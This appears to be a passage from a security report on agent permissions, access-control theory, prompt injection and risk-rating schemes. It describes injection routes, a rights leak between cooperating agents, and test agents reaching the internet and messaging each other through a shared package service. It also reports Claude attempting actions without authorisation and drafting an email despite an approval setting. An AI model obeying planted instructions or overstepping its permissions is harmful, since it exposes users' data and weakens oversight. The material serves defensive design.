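Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, the command for sharing a file checks that the subject sharing it owns it, then adds "read" to the other subject's cell for that file. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

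Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide this for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and builds an access table that imitates it:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next square.
2. The symbol in a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
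3. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject for the square the machine is reading.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary right will leak. Even for some fixed systems, no procedure can decide for every starting table whether it is safe.

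In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result stands. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which includes deleting a right and then restoring it. A more natural question is whether a right can appear in a cell that didn't contain it at the start, and they showed that this is undecidable too.

### Take-grant and other restricted systems

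The proof depends on creating subjects without limit, and agents can come close to this by starting further agents and opening accounts. But unlimited creation doesn't always make safety undecidable. In the take-grant model, which Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes, a system is a graph. An arrow from one point to another shows that the first has certain rights over the second, and only four rules can change a subject's rights:

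- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire the rights it holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it rights that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its rights.

These rules allow more than they seem to. Suppose a manager agent can take rights from a helper agent, and only the manager can read the customer database. The helper can still get access if the manager cooperates:

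1. The helper creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The manager takes the grant right over the folder from the helper.
3. The manager grants the folder the right to read the database.
4. The helper takes that right from the folder.

Rights can also flow down from the manager, although the arrangement appears to let them flow only up. This requires the two agents to cooperate, which is easy to achieve if planted instructions take over both.

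A procedure can still find every such leak. A subject can acquire a right only if something already holds that right and a suitable chain of take and grant links connects the subject to the holder. A new node is linked only to its creator, so adding nodes never connects separate parts of the graph. Checking for a chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

Bishop also covers theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any of its original holders granting it. The thief must be able to get the take right over one of those holders. An employee who refuses every request therefore offers little protection if an agent can copy their saved passwords.

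Other restrictions also make safety decidable, but some allow very little:

| Restriction | Can a procedure always decide safety? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | One command can't create a file and make its creator the owner |
| Nothing new can be created | Yes | The calculation may take impractically long |
| Nothing can be removed, and each command makes one check | Yes | A command can't require both a token and a network connection |
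| Nothing can be removed, and each command makes up to two checks | No | |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, quickly | Four rules can't express an expiry date or a spending limit |

The closure calculation for the container finished, even though it used rules with two checks, because it treated all new machines and agents as one kind of access, which made the list finite. This can overstate what a particular machine could reach, but it doesn't miss anything the rules allow.

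### Whether undecidability matters in practice

Useful safety analysis is still possible despite this result. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who would simply have to consider restricted or individual cases. Li and Tripunitara go further in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, calling it a myth that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, the common arrangement in which owners decide who may use their files. They give a procedure for deciding safety in one of the earliest such schemes, and its running time grows with the cube of the input's size. *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that take-grant, with some extensions, can reveal security flaws in existing systems.

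The undecidability result rules out a universal checker that accepts any set of permission rules and always gives the right answer. A company does not need one, because it can use a cautious answer that sometimes overstates what an agent can access.

An incomplete map is a bigger problem for agents. No calculation will include unknown tokens or undiscovered flaws. It is also hard to map what an agent could do with a shell or by emailing people.

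Li and Tripunitara also correct a mistake by Harrison and colleagues, who suggested deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking for leaks. A trusted subject that never starts anything can still serve as an intermediary. The same mistake would be easy to make with agents. If a company leaves its release pipeline off the map because it trusts the pipeline, its map will omit the route from the repository to the production servers.

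### Frozen lists, approvals, reclassification and closure

The simplest response is to freeze the list of tools when the task starts. This works well for an agent with a few narrow functions, such as looking up orders. It does much less for an agent with a shell, which can write new tools without adding to the list. The company also has to freeze the version of each tool and keep credentials out of the agent's reach. An agent that needs another package partway through the task has to stop or use a worse method. OpenAI's package service avoided this problem, but its test agents used the service to get onto the internet.

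Approving each addition keeps the agent more useful, and Progent's tests suggest that such requests can be fairly rare. But if one request lists 12 packages and each installs eight others, the user sees 12 names and gets 108 packages. The user may also be no better able than the agent to tell whether a package is safe. And approval covers only requests that go through the harness, so an agent that finds a password in a file may be able to use it without asking.

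With reclassification, the agent can grow, but its class changes too. A company could reassess the class whenever:

- someone adds a tool, package, skill or server, or an existing one changes;
- the agent obtains a credential or opens an account;
- the agent starts another agent or becomes able to exchange messages with one;
- an administrator changes the network or the files the agent can reach.

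When an agent gains a tool, package or account, its new class should apply before it can use the addition. The class should rise automatically but fall only after someone has removed the access and checked for leftover accounts and copied credentials. This rule interrupts work when the higher class requires supervision, so an overnight job might have to wait until morning for an employee to supervise it. The rule also depends on noticing the change, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had got online.

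Classifying an agent by its closure avoids most of these interruptions. The closure already includes anything the agent can gain through a known route, so gaining it doesn't change the agent's class. The class needs updating only if the map of routes was wrong or something outside the agent's control changes, such as an employee saving a new token in the project folder.

The main drawback is that many agents end up in the highest class. The agent in the container would be in that class because of one forgotten token, even if its job was to correct spelling. If the company then required supervision for every such agent, it would lose much of the benefit of using them, and staff might start ignoring the classes.

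A company can often fix this by shrinking the closure. Deleting the token would put the spelling agent in a much lower class without making it worse at its job. A release agent needs the repository, so it would stay in the higher class unless the company put a check between the repository and the production servers. It therefore seems best to base an agent's initial class on its closure and reclassify it after changes that were missing from the map. Frozen lists still suit agents whose tasks hardly vary, and approvals are most useful for the few additions that would enlarge the closure.

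## What operating systems and phone permissions teach about agent access

When many people began sharing one computer in the 1960s, its operating system had to keep each person's programs away from everyone else's files. Phones later posed a harder version of the problem, because their owners installed programs written by strangers. Developers now limit agents with many of the mechanisms used in these earlier systems.

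### The access matrix, rings and accounts

Butler Lampson described the access matrix in 1971. It is the table of rights that Harrison and colleagues later used in their proof. For example:

| | Price list | Contract | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | Read | Read, write | |
| Payroll program | | | Read, write |
| Office manager | Read, write | Read | Read |

The operating system checks the relevant cell before it carries out a request. Programs must not be able to skip this check, so the processor helps enforce it with privilege levels called rings. The core of the operating system, the kernel, runs in the innermost ring, and ordinary programs run in an outer one. If an ordinary program tries to operate the disk directly, the processor stops it and hands control to the kernel. To open a file, the program must call the kernel through a fixed entry point, where the kernel checks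 the program's rights.

An agent's harness has a similar role, since a model's request does nothing until the harness carries it out. But the harness is usually an ordinary program running under the user's account, so protection rings keep it out of the kernel but not out of the user's files.

Accounts add a second division, between ordinary users and administrators. On Unix, a program normally has all the rights of the person who starts it. The "sudo" command lets an authorised user run a single command as an administrator, and the "setuid" setting makes a program run with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents need something similar for their tools and tasks, so that extra rights don't become permanent. It describes current agents' controls as limited. One agent, IronClaw, has only four permissions for its sandboxed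 tools.

### Access lists and capabilities

Few systems store the whole matrix. With 1,000 programs and a million files, it would have a billion cells, almost all of them empty. An access list stores one column. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and the operating system checks whether the account making the request is on that list.

A capability system stores the rows instead. Each program holds references called capabilities, each of which identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. A program can pass a capability to another program, but it can't forge one, even if it knows the object's name.

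With access lists, the owner of the payroll file can easily see who may open it and remove anyone from the list. Finding everything that one agent can open is harder, because it means checking the list on every file. Capabilities make it easier to see what the agent can reach and harder to see who can reach the file. The owner must also plan ahead to be able to take a capability back, for example by giving the agent access through an intermediary that the owner can switch off.

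The tokens that online services issue resemble capabilities because holding one is often enough to use it. But a token's scope often covers a whole mailbox or calendar, whereas a capability can cover a single message.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold time on shared computers:

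1. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a system directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write files there.
3. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
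4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in the directory and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have fixed this, according to Hardy. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, the system directory didn't yet have its name when the programmers wrote the compiler, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in that directory. The company added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

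In a capability system, the company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

An agent that reads a hostile document can make a similar mistake. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and planted text tells it to email a contract to a stranger:

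| Hardy's compiler | The agent |
|---|---|
| A user supplies the name of the billing file | The document's author supplies instructions |
| The compiler can write in the system directory | The agent can use the employee's files and email |
| The operating system sees a permitted write | The email service sees a valid login |
| The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent sends the contract |

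Neither case requires a flaw in the systems that carry out the request. Capabilities would also help the agent. If it received only the supplier's document and a place to write the summary, it could not open the contract or send an email.

But capabilities protect an agent less than they protect the compiler. The compiler's programmers specify which capability each line of code uses, and a user's input can't change that, whereas an agent chooses how to use its capabilities after reading all the text together. If the task requires the agent to read the supplier's document, open the contract and send an email, planted text can still lead it to send the contract to the wrong person. Preventing this also requires limiting who the agent can email.

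### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles. All of them apply to agents:

| Principle | Meaning | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection simple enough to check | A short renaming function is easier to review than a shell |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Progent blocks any call that no rule allows |
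| Complete mediation | Check every access | Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools connected through MCP |
| Open design | Don't depend on keeping the mechanism secret | A bank's spending cap works even if an attacker knows about it |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | A payment needs the agent's request and a person's approval |
| Least privilege | Give only the access the task needs | An email token allows drafts but not sending |
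| Least common mechanism | Minimise what users share | OpenAI's test agents used a shared package service to exchange messages |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | People who see too many prompts may stop reading them |

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Claude Code's default is poor by this standard because it runs commands without a sandbox when a required component is missing.

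Complete mediation and psychological acceptability conflict if a person has to do the checking, so software has to check most of an agent's requests.

### From consent at installation to consent in use

Android sorts permissions into protection levels. The three main ones are:

| Level | Who grants it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system, automatically at installation | Using the internet |
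| Dangerous | The user | Reading contacts, location or the microphone |
| Signature | The system, if the app has the same developer's signature as the software that defined the permission | Functions that a company shares only among its own apps |

These levels rate each permission separately. An app that can read contacts and use the internet can send the contacts to its developer, but Android asks the user only about reading them. An agent's permissions can combine in the same way, as in Willison's lethal trifecta.

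Android originally showed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have had to request dangerous permissions while running. The user can refuse one and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later. Android 11 added one-time permissions and began removing permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for months.

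Apple relied more on reviewing apps before release. Early iPhones asked users about location but not about most other data, and in 2012 Apple extended the prompts to contacts, calendars and photos. Both systems now also let the user choose individual photos to share with an app. Choosing a photo grants the app access to it, much as Hardy's users would have passed the compiler a capability. This suits agents well, because a user who attaches one document to a request has already shown which document the task needs.

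### Accessibility services

A screen reader for a blind person has to read the text in every app, and a tool for someone who can't use a touchscreen has to press buttons in every app. Android lets developers build such tools as accessibility services. Once the user turns one on, it can read much of what other apps display and operate their controls.

A service with these powers can get around the ordinary permissions. Even if it has no permission to read the phone's contacts, it can open the contacts app and read the screen. Criminals have used accessibility services to steal money through banking apps. A computer-use agent has much the same access.

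Google has restricted Android's accessibility services without removing them. Its app store requires developers to declare how they use them. Since Android 13, users have had to take an extra step to turn on a service from an app installed outside an app store. Android 14 lets developers hide sensitive parts of their apps' screens from services that don't declare themselves to be accessibility tools. Apple is stricter. It doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps read or operate other apps this way, so users depend mainly on Apple's own tools.

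Platforms could apply both of Google's approaches to computer-use agents, by limiting which agents get such broad access and by letting a bank's app hide its payment screen from them. But a person who can't use a touchscreen may rely on an agent to pay bills, and hiding the screen would prevent that. The bank could instead let the agent see the screen and require the customer to confirm the payment.

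### Whether people pay attention to permissions

In 2011, researchers used a program called Stowaway to compare the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with the functions in their code. About a third of the apps requested permissions they didn't need. The researchers found signs that developers were trying to follow least privilege but sometimes failed because of poor documentation.

Users were not a reliable check on these requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

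Asking for permission at installation also doesn't account for the context in which an app later uses its access. For example, someone may want a map app to know their location during a journey but not overnight. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded permission use on the phones of 36 people and interviewed them afterwards. At least 80% would have liked to block at least one request, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third of requests.

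Asking the user before each of an agent's actions gives them more context for the decision, but it can produce too many prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

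Anthropic also reports a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

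Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, and someone with their own files at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

An earlier version of auto mode failed to block 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions without enough authorisation. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that in most of the missed cases it examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

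Setting rules in advance seems an obvious way to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions when it only had to arrange a trip:

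| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model for some actions, the participant for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant, through four rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that they were asked about. Participants had approved 90% of the excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

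After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules and approval of every action was statistically reliable. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that users protect themselves better if they can write their own rules.

People refused far more often in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. A developer in a long session sees a dangerous command much less often. This suggests that fewer, clearer prompts could help, although neither study tested those changes separately.

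### What carries over from apps to agents

Limits that an operating system enforces carry over well to agents, because the system can refuse to open a file whether the request comes from a calculator or an agent. Phone permission requests carry over less well, because they rely on an app having a fairly stable purpose.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a reviewer can analyse an app's code to find out why it needs a permission. A torch app that requests access to contacts looks suspicious. A general-purpose agent, however, could plausibly need almost any permission, and which ones it needs becomes clear only when a user gives it a task.

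*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works with code repositories. A token that could only read one repository would have stopped a particular attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve a different repository. A token broad enough for all three tasks would give more access to an attacker who planted instructions in the first.

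Apps and agents differ in degree. Apps receive updates, and some change their behaviour when their developer's server tells them to. Browsers run code from any website the user visits. They rely on the same-origin policy rather than asking the user to judge each program, though an agent can weaken that protection.

Users should be able to withdraw an agent's permissions, as they can with phone apps, but agent developers have not always made this possible. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder, and the session still had that access when they reopened it.

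The same tests showed that labels can mislead users about who decides. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, apparently because it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so the agent could open Gmail there even though the ordinary chat mode required approval.

### Setting permissions for each task

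If an agent needs different access for each task, its permissions could change with the task. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user write a request, such as one for access to July's calendar, and turns it into a formal permission for the user to review. It can also infer permissions from the task. Overlapping permissions remain a problem because removing one doesn't end access that another still covers.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, which selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. This works only if the plan is sound. If the agent has already read planted instructions and added a step that emails a stranger, even the smallest set of permissions for the plan will include permission to send email. Setting permissions from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else, is therefore safer.

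In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this approach on tasks from six departments of an invented company. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. The agent received only the predicted permissions that its department was entitled to. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100.

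To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. An agent with all 15 had 31 points:

| How the agent got its permissions | Average points per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | |
| Department's permissions | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Department's permissions, narrowed for the task | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Only about half a point of the final 4.85 came from permissions that the task didn't need. But part of the reduction came from removing permissions that tasks did need, and in 23% of tasks the agent lacked at least one of these. Noyan had decided beforehand that the model should leave no more than about 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and should reach a set level of precision. None of the versions tested met both conditions.

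The model can also grant too much if an attacker influences the task description. As a backstop, Noyan added rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests. Without the model to narrow permissions first, these rules blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks. The department's agents had permission to read uploaded files and send web requests, so the rule removed web access even for tasks that never opened an uploaded file. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after an agent has used the first, but did not test this.

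A company could let the agent request permissions it lacks. At Noyan's rate, 100 tasks a day would produce at least 23 requests. Employees who approved them without reading them would restore much of the access the system had removed.

The best time to ask for permission may be before the work starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. A company could list the permissions for a task beside its plan, then test whether employees notice an unnecessary one.

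## Rating an agent by its access, and what deployed agents can do

A company with hundreds of agents can't study every permission each one holds. It needs a rating that staff can use to decide which agents to examine first and how closely to supervise them. The rating has to combine very different facts, for example that an agent can read medical records, can't send email and works overnight without supervision.

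### Singapore's risk factors

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, treats risk as a function of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists factors that affect each:

| Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the use can tolerate | How freely the agent chooses its steps |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
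| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
| Whether the agent can write, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent |
| How easily someone can reverse its changes | How complex the whole system is, for example if several agents interact |

External systems appear in both columns because they can receive leaked data and supply planted instructions. Closing the connection therefore reduces both impact and likelihood.

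The two tables in the framework give no weights, so two companies could use the same factors and rate the same agent differently.

### Dayos's three tiers

The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

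| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production releases, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

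Dayos's approach gives one agent three levels of supervision, so the riskiest tickets don't slow down the rest. But the agent itself judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a misleading ticket might end up in the wrong tier. The tiers firmly limit the agent only if its account lacks the permissions for Tier 3 work.

Some of the tier assignments are also debatable. Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back doesn't undo what the impostor has read. A reviewer audits a sample of Tier 1 tickets only every two weeks, so they may find such a mistake too late. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, although granting someone access usually means changing a permission.

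### Amazon's four scopes

AWS illustrates its four scopes with versions of an agent that schedules meetings:

| Scope | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Searches calendars for a free time but can't book it |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and needs approval before it sends invitations |
| 3. Supervised agency | Books the meeting without further approval once a person has asked for it |
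| 4. Full agency | Notices in the notes of one meeting that people agreed to meet again, and books the next one unprompted |

The agents in Scopes 2 to 4 have almost the same access. All three read calendars and send invitations, and only the Scope 4 agent also needs the meeting notes. The main change in access is between Scope 1 and Scope 2. The later scopes differ mainly in autonomy, meaning who starts the work and whether anyone approves it.

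Huang (2025), in the Cloud Security Alliance article *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, argues that the four scopes have no clear place for an agent that can only read but runs continuously on its own. Huang also objects to the name "No Agency", because a read-only agent still decides which sources to open and how to combine them.

Huang proposes two separate scales and multiplies them:

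| | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Separating the scales is an improvement, but the scores contradict one of Huang's own examples. A fraud-detection agent that reads millions of transactions a day without supervision, but can only raise alerts, scores 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2. Huang calls the first agent "inherently lower risk" than the second, despite its higher score.

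### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, rate an agent by the kinds of action it can take rather than by its individual tools. They point out that many search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code-hosting site can allow many different actions. They call these kinds of action "capabilities", a term that in most cases is closer to an agent's action space than to model capability. They list 13 capabilities, including internet access, code execution, business transactions and official communication with outsiders.

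A company applies the framework in four steps:

1. It lists the agent's capabilities.
2. It looks up the risks that a central register links to those capabilities, along with the risks common to all agents.
3. It rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, taking into account how it will use the agent.
4. It keeps the risks that reach its thresholds and adopts the controls that the register recommends for them.

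In one worked example, an invented agent that researches topics on the web has 38 possible risks. Khoo and colleagues rate one of them, planted instructions on web pages, 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Ten risks remain after they apply thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these call for 17 controls. A second invented agent, which builds web applications and releases them for testing, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 remain.

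The two totals don't show how much riskier the second agent is, because its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3. The first example also seems to contain a mistake, since by the register's numbering, three of the ten remaining risks come from capabilities the research agent doesn't have, such as computer use. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

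### Three agents compared

Suppose a company has these three agents:

- **The research assistant** answers employees' questions using any page on the web and a folder of confidential reports. It can't change any files.
- **The coding agent** has a shell and a copy of one project in a container with no network connection or credentials. It works for hours by itself, and an employee reviews the code before anyone uses it.
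- **The refund agent** answers customers' emails as they arrive. It can look up orders and refund up to $50 at a time, and it passes larger refunds to an employee.

The grades below are based on each scheme's definitions and do not come from the schemes' developers. The last row covers one major risk for each agent. Its first pair of numbers comes from Khoo and colleagues' research example, and the other two pairs are rough judgements.

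| | Research assistant | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's factors that raise the risk | Sensitive data, external systems | Autonomy, complex tasks, many possible actions | Money, sensitive data, text from customers |
| Amazon's scope, from 1 to 4 | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Huang's score, from 1 to 9 | 3 | **9** | 6 |
| Impact and likelihood of one major risk, each from 1 to 5 | **Planted instructions: 4 and 5** | Deleted files: 1 and 4 | Improper refund: 2 and 4 |

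Each of the three numerical schemes ranks a different agent as the riskiest. The refund agent is in Amazon's top scope because it starts work without waiting for an employee, and the $50 limit does not affect this rating. The coding agent gets Huang's top score because it reads, writes and works unsupervised, although it can only damage a copy of the project. It would get the same score if it had access to the live project and an open network.

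Khoo and colleagues' method takes the container and the refund limit into account, because both reduce the impact. But the result depends on which scenario the rater has in mind. A single wrong refund of $50 may deserve an impact rating of 2. If planted text could trigger 400 of them in a day, the company could lose $20,000, and the rating might be a 4.

The research assistant gets Amazon's lowest scope and Huang's lowest score of the three because it has no write access. CAISI's grid also counts web research as read-only. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix has no column that fits the refund agent. Meta's Rule of Two would flag both agents because each takes in text from strangers, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world.

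### Adding scores, taking the worst and checking combinations

A company that wants a single rating could score several factors and add them up, use only the worst score, or look for dangerous combinations. Here are the same three agents with invented scores from 0 to 3:

| | Research assistant | Coding agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Text from strangers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
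| Effects outside its own environment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Range of actions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** | **10** |
| **Worst score** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| **First three factors all present** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

Adding is simple and uses all the information, but it treats every point as equally important. If the company stops the research assistant from sending data out, the total falls only from 11 to 10, even though planted instructions can no longer make the assistant leak the reports. The assistant would then tie with the refund agent, which still has the whole combination. Having someone approve the assistant's searches would lower its total further, but would protect the reports only if the approver noticed data hidden in a web address.

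Rating an agent by its worst score prevents a good score on one factor from offsetting a bad score on another. But it gives too many agents the worst possible rating. If each of ten factors independently has a 20% chance of the worst possible score, about 89% of agents will have at least one, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The rating also doesn't change when an agent with one serious problem gains a second.

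Checking combinations comes closest to the way many of the attacks work, but someone has to know which combinations are dangerous. Khoo and colleagues' 13 capabilities can form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Their framework treats risks from combinations as residual risks, which a company has to look for after applying the controls. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system and so narrows the search to combinations an attacker could use.

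A combination check can miss an agent that reads only trusted instructions but could delete the customer database by mistake. The company therefore needs a second test for the largest loss the agent could cause, including the total loss from repeated small actions.

It seems best to run both tests first and use the total only to rank the agents that pass. The tests should cover everything in an agent's closure, not just the tools it starts with. In its guidance on OpenClaw, IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, but agents that can exchange messages still need to be tested together.

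### Which tools developers install

Rating an agent is harder when its tools can do almost anything, and such tools are common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates, unsuitable entries and servers without clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into CAISI's three types: perception, reasoning and action. It also judged whether each server was for a narrow purpose, such as using one company's service, or a general one, such as controlling a browser. Stein then used monthly download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers, to estimate use:

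| | Share of all published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 | Share of downloads, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 36% | 27% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools | 14% | 41% | 50% |

Action tools account for most of the tools developers download, although they are a minority of those published. Their share of downloads rose overall, and it rose more among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools drove much of the growth, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action tools.

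Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein estimated the stakes from a US survey in which workers rate the consequences of their decisions. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But a tool's occupation is only a rough guide to its risk, because many tools for high-stakes occupations handle minor tasks. For example, medical tools may process images but not authorise prescriptions.

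Agents also help create the tools that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in the first month of development for 28% of servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among new servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures probably understate the share, because they count only visible traces, such as a coding agent credited as co-author. They don't show that agents built tools without being asked or gave themselves access to them.

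To check the classifications, Stein had people with graduate degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 items. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools when choosing between perception, reasoning and action. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7. When they chose between general and narrow purposes, agreement was 72% and kappa only 0.3. The rise in action tools is therefore better supported than the smaller rise in general-purpose tools.

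Stein also treats downloads as use, counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, a single installation adds nine uses to the action total, even if the agent only reads. The action share could rise because popular servers added more action tools or because developers switched to servers that already had them. The data also leave out private tools and most remote servers. The counts are good evidence that developers give agents more ways to act, but weaker evidence of how often agents act.

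### Which actions agents take

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. It covers 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from requests that customers' software sent to Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
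- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The last figure is low compared with the share of MCP tools that Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible in their draft labels, about 21%. The two samples are too different for a precise comparison, but agents may well use their most dangerous tools much less often than their ordinary ones. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and coding agents spend much of their time reading and editing files.

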